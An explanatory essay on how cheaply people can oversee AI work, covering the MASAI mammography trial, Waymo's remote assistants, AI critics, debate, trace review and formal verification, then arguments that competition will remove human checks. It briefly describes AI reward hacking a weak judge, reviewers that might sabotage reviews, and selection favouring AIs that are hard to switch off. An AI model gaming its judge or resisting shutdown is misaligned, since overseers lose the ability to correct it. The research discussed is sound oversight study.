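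*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The groups were almost equal in size, and radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The rate of false positives was not significantly higher with AI.

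Those figures don't show how many cancers each method missed, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the final count as 82 with AI and 93 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But the trial was designed to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

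So the catch rate rose while human work fell by almost half. The trial can't show how much of this came from reading fewer images twice, because the same radiologists also saw the AI's marks, which may have helped them find cancers that a single unaided reader would have missed. The trial was also limited to one centre, 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of scanner.

The radiologists kept a lot of authority. A person read every mammogram, and only people decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. A reader who was unsure could refer the case to a meeting of two radiologists. Readers were supposed to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, so they could overrule the AI even in those cases. But mammograms with low AI scores no longer got an automatic second reading, so if the one reader missed a cancer in one of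 them, no other radiologist would look.

Gommers said in a statement quoted by AJMC, a medical news site, that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each examination. Of the first 39,996 women screened with AI, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Reading those women's images made up about two thirds of the radiologists' remaining work but found only 2.5% of the cancers. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would have to read for about 100 hours to find one cancer. Health services that want to save more money will be under pressure to drop that reading, but MASAI didn't test doing so.

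### One person for 43 robotaxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has people answer questions from its cars instead of reviewing every decision. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote assistance worker, who answers and returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The company's letter to Senator Edward Markey of the same date gives the same staffing figure and "over 3,000" vehicles.

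Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for a question. This excludes other staff, such as mechanics.

The public can estimate the human time per ride but not the catch rate, so it can't work out how much good those two minutes do. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that the rate of requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But it withheld the frequency of requests and its official ratio of workers to vehicles as trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often remote staff step in.

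Waymo's remote workers have much less authority than the Swedish radiologists. They can answer a car's question or suggest a path, and the car can reject the suggestion. They can't steer or brake. A specially trained team has a tool that could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. The workers neither approve every decision nor watch the cars continuously, so if a car's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision and sends no question, they have no chance to correct it.

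When a car does follow a remote worker's advice, the advice can make things worse. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car sent a worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but the car had been right to stop, and the worker's answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Waymo and Tesla both told Markey that they review samples of their remote workers' past cases, which is a form of audit sampling.

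Escalation can also fail when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a spike in these requests created a backlog. The staff was large enough for an ordinary day but could not keep up when thousands of signals failed together, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

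Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks don't depend on a timely answer and can pull safely off the road if none comes. That helps on a motorway, but a taxi stuck at a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over. Waymo announced a software update and better emergency procedures, rather than more staff for emergencies. The update gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

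Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At February's ratio of remote workers to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 workers on duty at any time. Waymo expects the rate of requests to keep falling, so it will probably need fewer.

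## Making each human check faster

Waymo's remote workers answer a narrow question, such as whether a school bus is loading children, but the invoice clerk gets a whole invoice and has to find the problem as well as judge it. Suppose she spends eight and a half of her ten minutes opening the purchase order, finding the delivery record and searching old payments for a duplicate. If software did that and she still caught as many errors, she could finish in 90 seconds, and she would be worth paying for even if the agent got only one invoice in 200 wrong.

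### Pointing to likely faults

An AI critic is a model that checks another system's work and marks possible mistakes. For a duplicate invoice, it might show that the company paid the same supplier the same amount on 3 March and link to that payment. A clerk could then confirm or dismiss the warning in seconds.

A short check can find many more defects if the reviewer looks in the right place first. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer searched another AI's drafts for planted defects and could look up only a set number of lines. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With one lookup, it picked the defective line about twice as often as random choice would have, but it still missed about two thirds of the defects, so choosing well only partly made up for having fewer lookups.

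The same experiment also let the reviewer choose how much to check. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate, much as the break-even condition predicts for a firm.

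Software companies already use critics on code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs in a proposed change and recheck their findings to remove false alarms. The tool then ranks the remaining findings by severity. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Neither figure measures how many bugs the tool missed or how much time it saved the engineers, who still approve each change.

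The critic costs $15 to $25 per review, and an average review takes about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). At $60 an hour, the same money would buy 15 to 25 minutes of a person's time. The critic pays for itself only if it shortens the human review by more than that, or finds bugs worth the difference.

Critics also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on them. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. An invoice company could guard against the omissions it can foresee with a simple rule, such as refusing to pay when there is no delivery record. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which take up more human time when a reviewer combines several critics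 and has to read the false alarms from all of them.

People who had seen both AI and human reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, thought that AI critics and human reviewers noticed different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of the conference's reviewers and organisers, in which 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. A reviewer who reads only the passages the AI marked saves the most time but misses the points it overlooked. Trębacz and colleagues found that 80% of reactions to OpenAI's code reviewer were positive, but Trębacz also warned that developers might rely on it too much.

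### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers use the term "amplified oversight" to mean having AI help people supervise AI, even AI that is better than they are at the task. A fast review adds nothing if the reviewer always accepts the AI's answer, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a danger when the answer comes with a persuasive explanation.

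*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an AI's work to show the people checking it. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. A person working alone was right about 75.1% of the sentences, and an AI fact-checker was right about 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about only 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right about 71.3%. Sending those 280 to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

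The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output on the difficult sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, and overall they did not significantly beat people with no help. Showing people only the search results and quotations from web pages worked better. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not measurably lower their scores.

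Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3% when people judged the 280 sentences with the help of evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. People with evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour, roughly the average across the ten versions of the experiment, one of which offered no help. The evidence seems to have improved people's judgment without making them much faster. The large saving in human time came from asking people about only one sentence in seven.

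For the invoice clerk, these results suggest a screen with the order and the delivery record side by side and no green tick. The screen might need to change as she improves, because in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it was hard to find useful help for judges who can see the answers of an AI that is usually right.

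Jain and colleagues see "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops" if AI alone consistently beats a person working with AI. They therefore want researchers to look for arrangements in which the pair does better, known as complementarity, and call this one of the few technical ways to keep people involved. They expect such arrangements to remain possible because people and AI have different weaknesses, people are the authority on what people value, and an AI reviewer might one day sabotage its own reviews.

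A commenter on the researchers' blog post disputed the point about values. The commenter argued that a committee of people is a physical system, so an AI good enough at prediction could work out what the committee would decide and act on that without the committee meeting. This is close to Christiano's counterfactual loop. The researchers replied that somebody would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and that an AI might behave differently in use than it had in testing. They are right that the predictions would need continued testing, but a random audit could do that, so their reply doesn't give a company a reason to have a person judge every decision.

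### Two AIs argue and a person judges

Debate is meant to prevent deference by giving the reviewer an argument for each side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs defend opposite answers, and the reviewer decides which is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the reviewer doesn't have to find the flaw in a false answer, because the opposing AI will point it out.

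Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on technical subjects that most people know little about. In one, the judge had to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s:

- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which significantly constrained an existing market.
- The United States funded exploratory research into such flights, then lost interest after concluding that they weren't viable.

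The researchers counted the first statement as true. The judge picked a statement, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

In the opening round, the debater for the first statement cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States because of sonic booms. The other debater argued that research had never produced a reliable supersonic airliner, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who knew nothing about aviation policy could now consider the easier question of whether Concorde had really flown passengers. After the third round, the judge chose again.

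The "existing market" was questionable because, by the first debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial flight. A stronger opponent could have pointed this out. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

Each debater could write up to 100 words per round, so a debate was at most 600 words, or about three minutes of reading. Among 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate clearly did better than the single adviser, but judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. Combining three judges' votes, weighted by their confidence,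 raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Earlier experiments had produced much higher scores by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate had no consistent advantage over letting AI judges answer directly. The invoice clerk's position is closer to that of the judges in the first two experiments, because the two AIs could read the order, the delivery record and the payment history before she opened any of them.

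Judging by reported times, debate isn't yet cheap. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after questioning two AI debaters, who could cite scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Each task took about 11 minutes. The 6.9-percentage-point gain from debate amounts to one extra correct answer for every 14 or 15 debates, which would cost about $160 in judges' time at $60 an hour. That could be worth paying to avoid a $500 error, but the clerk's ordinary ten-minute check is better value if it catches 80% of errors.

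Debate could be cheaper to use in training, which developers pay for only once. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to solve mathematics problems by pleasing a weaker AI judge soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a second model argued against its answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses debate mainly to score a model's answers for training. Neither method needs a person to judge each debate. But Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently help weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

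### Splitting a task into parts

Even when a task is very long, debate can in theory leave a person only one step to check. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one AI, called Alice, writes out every step of a computation. Another, called Bob, either accepts the whole thing or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge has to read at most

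log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the number that identifies Bob's step. The other three bits are the result Alice claimed for the step and the two inputs she used. A million steps need about 23 bits and a billion need about 33, so a thousandfold increase in the AI's work adds only ten bits to the judge's.

Suppose the invoice agent writes that the company ordered 40 chairs at $90 each, that 38 arrived, that nobody has paid for them yet, and that it will therefore pay $3,420. The clerk checks this only if a critic objects. If the critic objects that the delivery record shows 36 chairs, she opens that record and can ignore the price, the multiplication and the payment history.

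Her catch rate then depends on the critic. The theorem assumes that an honest Bob always finds any mistake Alice makes, but a real critic can miss one, especially if it shares a blind spot with the agent. The theorem also assumes that the judge can settle each step correctly, which is easy for a delivery count but much harder for a claim such as "this supplier is unreliable".

A task may not split cleanly into parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best previous debate method works for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, which roughly means that small mistakes about the parts don't overturn the answer about the whole. The paper proves that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do better than its own on this class of problems. A decision to drop a supplier might depend on a dozen impressions of quality, price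 and trust. If they nearly balance, misjudging any one slightly could reverse the decision, so checking the parts separately would give the company little assurance.

### Reading an agent's record

Most people who check agents today work from a trace, the agent's record of its plan, its actions and the pages it visited, with no opposing AI to help them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

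Participants in the first study used the ordinary trace and found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for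 the others. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of these differences. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the specification. Participants could click on a requirement to go to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

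| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. People caught errors 15% faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly because they rejected fewer correct answers. Strictly, this meets the target of less human time at the same catch rate, but the overall time saving was only 5%, and with so few participants that saving could be due to chance.

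The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again. The interface may have encouraged this confidence. If the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the interface repeated the claim with a green tick beside it.

### When a program checks every step

In mathematics, people can already leave almost all of the checking to a program. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take a person almost 600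 days. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks.

The proof could be checked this quickly because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. A person has to read the theorem's statement, which is a few lines long, and make sure that it and its definitions mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The person also has to confirm that the proof uses no extra axioms, and Lean can list the ones it uses. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because even a deceptive model could not get a false step accepted unless the checking program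 had a bug.

This works because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want proved. The invoice company can do that for part of its task. It could specify that its software never pays the same invoice number twice and never pays more than the amount ordered, and a program could check a proof that the software obeys. But the company also wants to pay only for goods that arrived in good condition from a supplier that exists, and a proof about the software can't establish either of those facts.

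People often don't know exactly what they want until they see a result. Ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Other participants changed their request while the agent was working. A program could have proved that the agent's arithmetic was right for any of these requests, but a person had to choose among them.

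In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets an exact specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. Developers have since put verified code into everyday products, including some of the cryptography in Firefox. An AI that can write 17 million lines of proof could greatly reduce the human labor needed for this kind of assurance.

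People would still have to get the specification right, along with any assumptions about the world outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and storage. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

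## The case that every human step is eventually outcompeted

Every method described so far leaves something for a person to do, even if it is only reading the statement of a theorem or auditing 300 invoices a month. Some researchers expect competition to remove even that work. In their view, making a check cheaper helps it last longer, but as long as it costs a firm more than it saves, firms that skip it will grow faster and eventually replace those that keep it.

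### Evolution without genes

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI agents vary because companies give them different goals and limits. Traits are retained because developers build new agents out of old ones and copy their rivals' successes. The agents that spread fastest are those that users find useful, or that merely seem useful.

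The same reasoning applies to the companies that use the agents. Some invoice companies have a clerk approve payments and others don't. Each company mostly does next year what it did this year, and new companies copy the successful ones. If the companies without clerks have lower costs, they grow faster and tend to replace the companies with clerks, even if no manager ever dismisses one. This tendency of variants that grow or spread faster to replace others is called selection pressure.

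Managers may dismiss the person who checks an AI's work. In a hypothetical story from Hendrycks, people at a company check an AI's output carefully at first, but the company drops the checks after months or years without needing to correct anything. It then gives the AI vaguer instructions, asking for a new campaign based on past successes instead of describing each advertisement in detail. It also gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people so that it can carry out its plans.

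The early part of that story is easy to believe, though a long run without corrections may only mean that the clerk has stopped reading.

Selection among the agents could also weaken a person's power to stop them. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one tightly integrated into a company's daily operations. Companies will switch off the first more often, so the AIs that remain in use will tend to be those that are hard to switch off. A clerk on the loop might still have a stop button but hesitate to press it because doing so would also halt the warehouse.

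The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), describing how unguided competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while eliminating everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers outsource more and more of their functions to specialised modules until there may be nobody conscious left. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Hendrycks likewise writes that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

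### The price of waiting for a person

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains why the pressure should grow as AI improves. A tool AI gives answers and leaves people to act on them, as a map application suggests a route for a person to drive. An agent AI takes the actions itself. Restricting AI to tools would keep a human in the loop, but Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because they are faster and learn better.

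The argument about speed again uses Amdahl's law, which implies that removing the person gives a larger speedup as the software gets faster. If an invoice agent and a clerk each take ten minutes, removing the clerk makes the process twice as fast. If the agent takes six seconds, removing the clerk makes it about 100 times as fast.

Hendrycks estimates that chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a second of human thought would be equivalent to 11 days for an AI. At that rate, the clerk's ten-minute check would correspond to 19 years. This comparison overstates the gap with current AI, since a model needs an enormous number of chip operations to write one sentence. Even so, a payment that sits in a queue for a week waits far longer than the agent took to prepare it.

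The argument about learning is that an AI that can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run will learn more from less data. It should therefore become better than a tool even at answering questions, and it can still act as a tool by only giving advice. An agent that has to wait for approval before every experiment loses part of this advantage.

Gwern also describes the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among the software's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because of the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mostly help to prepare openings. People lost their role during games because they stopped improving the moves, which is a separate reason from delay for removing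 them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the argument to the whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage and possibly make them uncompetitive. Employers have to follow wage and safety rules and pay taxes on human labour, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Firms also have less reason to train people for jobs they expect to automate. An invoice company that expects to replace its clerks in three years won't teach new ones to spot fraud, so its oversight will get worse before the agent can work without it.

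### When no single firm can stop it

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that automates most of a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and the rest begin to fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. They switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks run by people.

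In this story, the cost of a human step depends partly on what everyone else does. A week in the clerk's queue does little harm while suppliers are just as slow. Once the suppliers' agents settle accounts in seconds, the suppliers may offer better terms to customers who can do the same. An oversight step could therefore become more expensive even if the clerk works as quickly as before.

Critch retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who still get there even if someone wanders off or someone else takes the lead. On this view, persuading one company to keep its clerks would change which companies grow but not how the industry ends up.

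In the version with automated banks, governments face the same problem. Regulators demand detailed reports on companies' activities, but some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules either relax them or become less important. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' work would also have less reason to listen to them. If so, laws meant to resist competitive pressure would be subject to it too.

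Competition can also leave a person in place with nothing useful to do. In another of Critch's stories, two hostile countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers give the order, but they have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts the same catastrophic war in both. The officers' oversight isn't meaningful because they have no independent information and no real discretion.

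### How long selection takes

None of these stories includes a rate. To get one, suppose that half of an industry keeps people in the loop and half doesn't, and that the overseen half grows more slowly by a fixed amount *g* each year. After *t* years, the size of the overseen half relative to the rest has fallen to

*e*^(−*gt*)

and its share of the whole industry is 1/(1 + *e*^(*gt*)). A gap of 20 percentage points means *g* = 0.20.

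| Growth gap | Overseen share after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Years until share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 23 |
| 5 points | 38% | 22% | 8% | 92 |
| 1 point | 48% | 44% | 38% | 460 |

Cutting the gap from 20 points to one makes the decline take 20 times as long, but the overseen share still falls towards zero. On these assumptions, only oversight with no net cost or a rule that binds everyone would stop the decline.

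A modest oversight cost can produce a large gap in growth. Suppose a firm earns ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, reinvests it all, and needs a dollar of investment for each extra dollar of annual sales. It grows by 10% a year. If oversight costs one cent per dollar of sales, growth falls to 9%. Christiano thought society could handle an efficiency gap of roughly 10%. If oversight raises all of the firm's costs by that much, it takes nine of the ten cents of profit and growth falls to 1%. Firms like this fall to a 1% share in about 50 years.

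The growth gap has to include what the checks save as well as what they cost, so selection favours firms whose checks pay for themselves. People who expect every human step to disappear can reply that every check will eventually stop doing so. A five-second glance at an invoice costs about eight cents at $60 an hour. Even if it caught 80% of errors, and each error cost $500, it would cost more than it saved once the agent got fewer than about one invoice in 4,800 wrong. The agent's error rate can keep falling, but a person can't check an invoice much faster than that.

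This is a strong argument that every human step is eventually outcompeted, but it applies to checking invoices one by one, not to auditing a fixed number of them. It also assumes that the loss from each error stays the same, although people might trust a more accurate agent with larger payments.

### What would change the end point

The table assumes that the growth gap never changes, no law requires oversight, no customer pays extra for it, and no firm changes its mind. Even Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

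In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model to make the assumptions explicit, when evolutionary biology and economics both have many such models. He wanted a model to include people spreading the AIs that please them and contracts that give an AI a reason to do what its user wants.

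If a fifth of an industry's revenue comes from customers who insist on human approval, firms with human oversight keep about a fifth of the market, however fast their rivals grow elsewhere. If enough customers pay a little extra for oversight, those firms grow as fast as their rivals. Both results require that customers can tell whether the oversight is real.

Contracts are harder to apply. Employers who can't watch a worker's effort often pay for results instead, and Cowen suggests that people could do the same with AIs. An invoice company that did this might not need to check each payment, but it is unclear what the invoice agent would lose by performing badly. A contract with the agent's developer is more plausible because the developer has money to lose.

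The result also changes if the growth gap shrinks over time. If the gap starts at 20 points and halves every two years, it never reaches zero, but the total growth lost over all future years is finite, so the overseen share levels off at about 36%. If the gap halves only every ten years, the share levels off at about 5%. A fixed-size audit has the same effect because its cost becomes a smaller fraction of sales as the company grows. If the audit starts at 1% of sales and sales grow by 10% a year, audited firms keep about 48% of the industry indefinitely.

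The gap could also widen, as Amdahl's law and the production web both suggest. If it starts at one percentage point and doubles every five years, the overseen share falls to 1% in about 30 years, compared with 460 if the gap stays constant. The starting cost of oversight therefore matters less than whether that cost later rises or falls.

Firms can change their minds, too. An expensive accident or a nervous insurer might persuade a company to bring its clerk back. Let *m* be the share of the unsupervised part of the industry that adopts oversight each year, and *x* the overseen share of the whole. Slower growth costs the overseen part *g* × *x* × (1 − *x*) a year, and switching adds *m* × (1 − *x*). These balance when

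*x* = *m*/*g*

provided *m* is smaller than *g*. If 0.5% of the unsupervised part switches each year, the overseen share settles at 2.5% when the growth gap is 20 points, and at 50% when it is one point. Biologists use similar arithmetic to explain why harmful mutations persist in a population when new ones keep appearing.

So cheap oversight can do more than delay the loss of human checks, as long as something keeps leading firms to readopt it. But firms also copy rivals who have dropped their checks. If 5% of the overseen part dropped its checks this way each year, its share would be about 8% instead of 50%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI oversight, and the outcome depends on them far more than on Lewontin's conditions.

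### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think it resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders produced meek, obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones breed. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people with foresight needn't favour AI that seeks power or its own survival.

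That is a good reply to its target, Hendrycks's prediction about the character of future AI, but it is much less convincing in the clerk's case. Her company's managers also have foresight, and if they want cheap invoice processing, they will choose the agent that can work without her. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed dogs to fight.

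The two sides also draw different lessons from the history of technology. Hendrycks points out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and developers later gave up this transparency for the better performance of deep learning. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose their passengers, and security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Regulation also helped, but they concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and because engineers don't understand its inner workings the way they understand a reactor's.

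The aviation example shows that competition can reward safety when customers notice failures and care about them. Plane crashes are hard to miss, but the bank customer whom Rupawalla's agents left $344.20 short might never notice the error, so competition gives the bank little reason to check the agents' work.

For AI to stay domesticated, Boudry and Friederich say, people "must always stay in control" of which systems are copied. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", which the two philosophers agree could be gravely dangerous. Their reply to Hendrycks therefore depends on keeping at least one human step. That step takes relatively little work, because people make one release decision per model rather than one decision per invoice.

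### What a delay is worth

If people will eventually leave the loop anyway, the value of cheap oversight depends on how they use the time it adds. Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed a related question in the comments under his post *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). The post proposed more work on AI that complements people, including benchmarks for how well a person and an AI perform together. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked why this would help if full automation soon followed.

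Douglas agreed that full automation was the likely outcome by default. But he thought the period when AI is better than people, and a person with AI is better still, would be crucial for getting useful things done. Researchers could lengthen it by making people more capable sooner and by delaying the point when people become redundant.

Greenblatt doubted that they could lengthen it by much. The best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he added that businesses already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive. Douglas admitted that Greenblatt might be right about the timing.

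Greenblatt's objection is stronger against some oversight tools than others. An AI critic that finds errors for a clerk could also help train an agent that makes fewer errors, which would lead to the clerk being replaced sooner. A screen that shows the purchase order beside the delivery record helps the clerk work faster without making the agent more capable.

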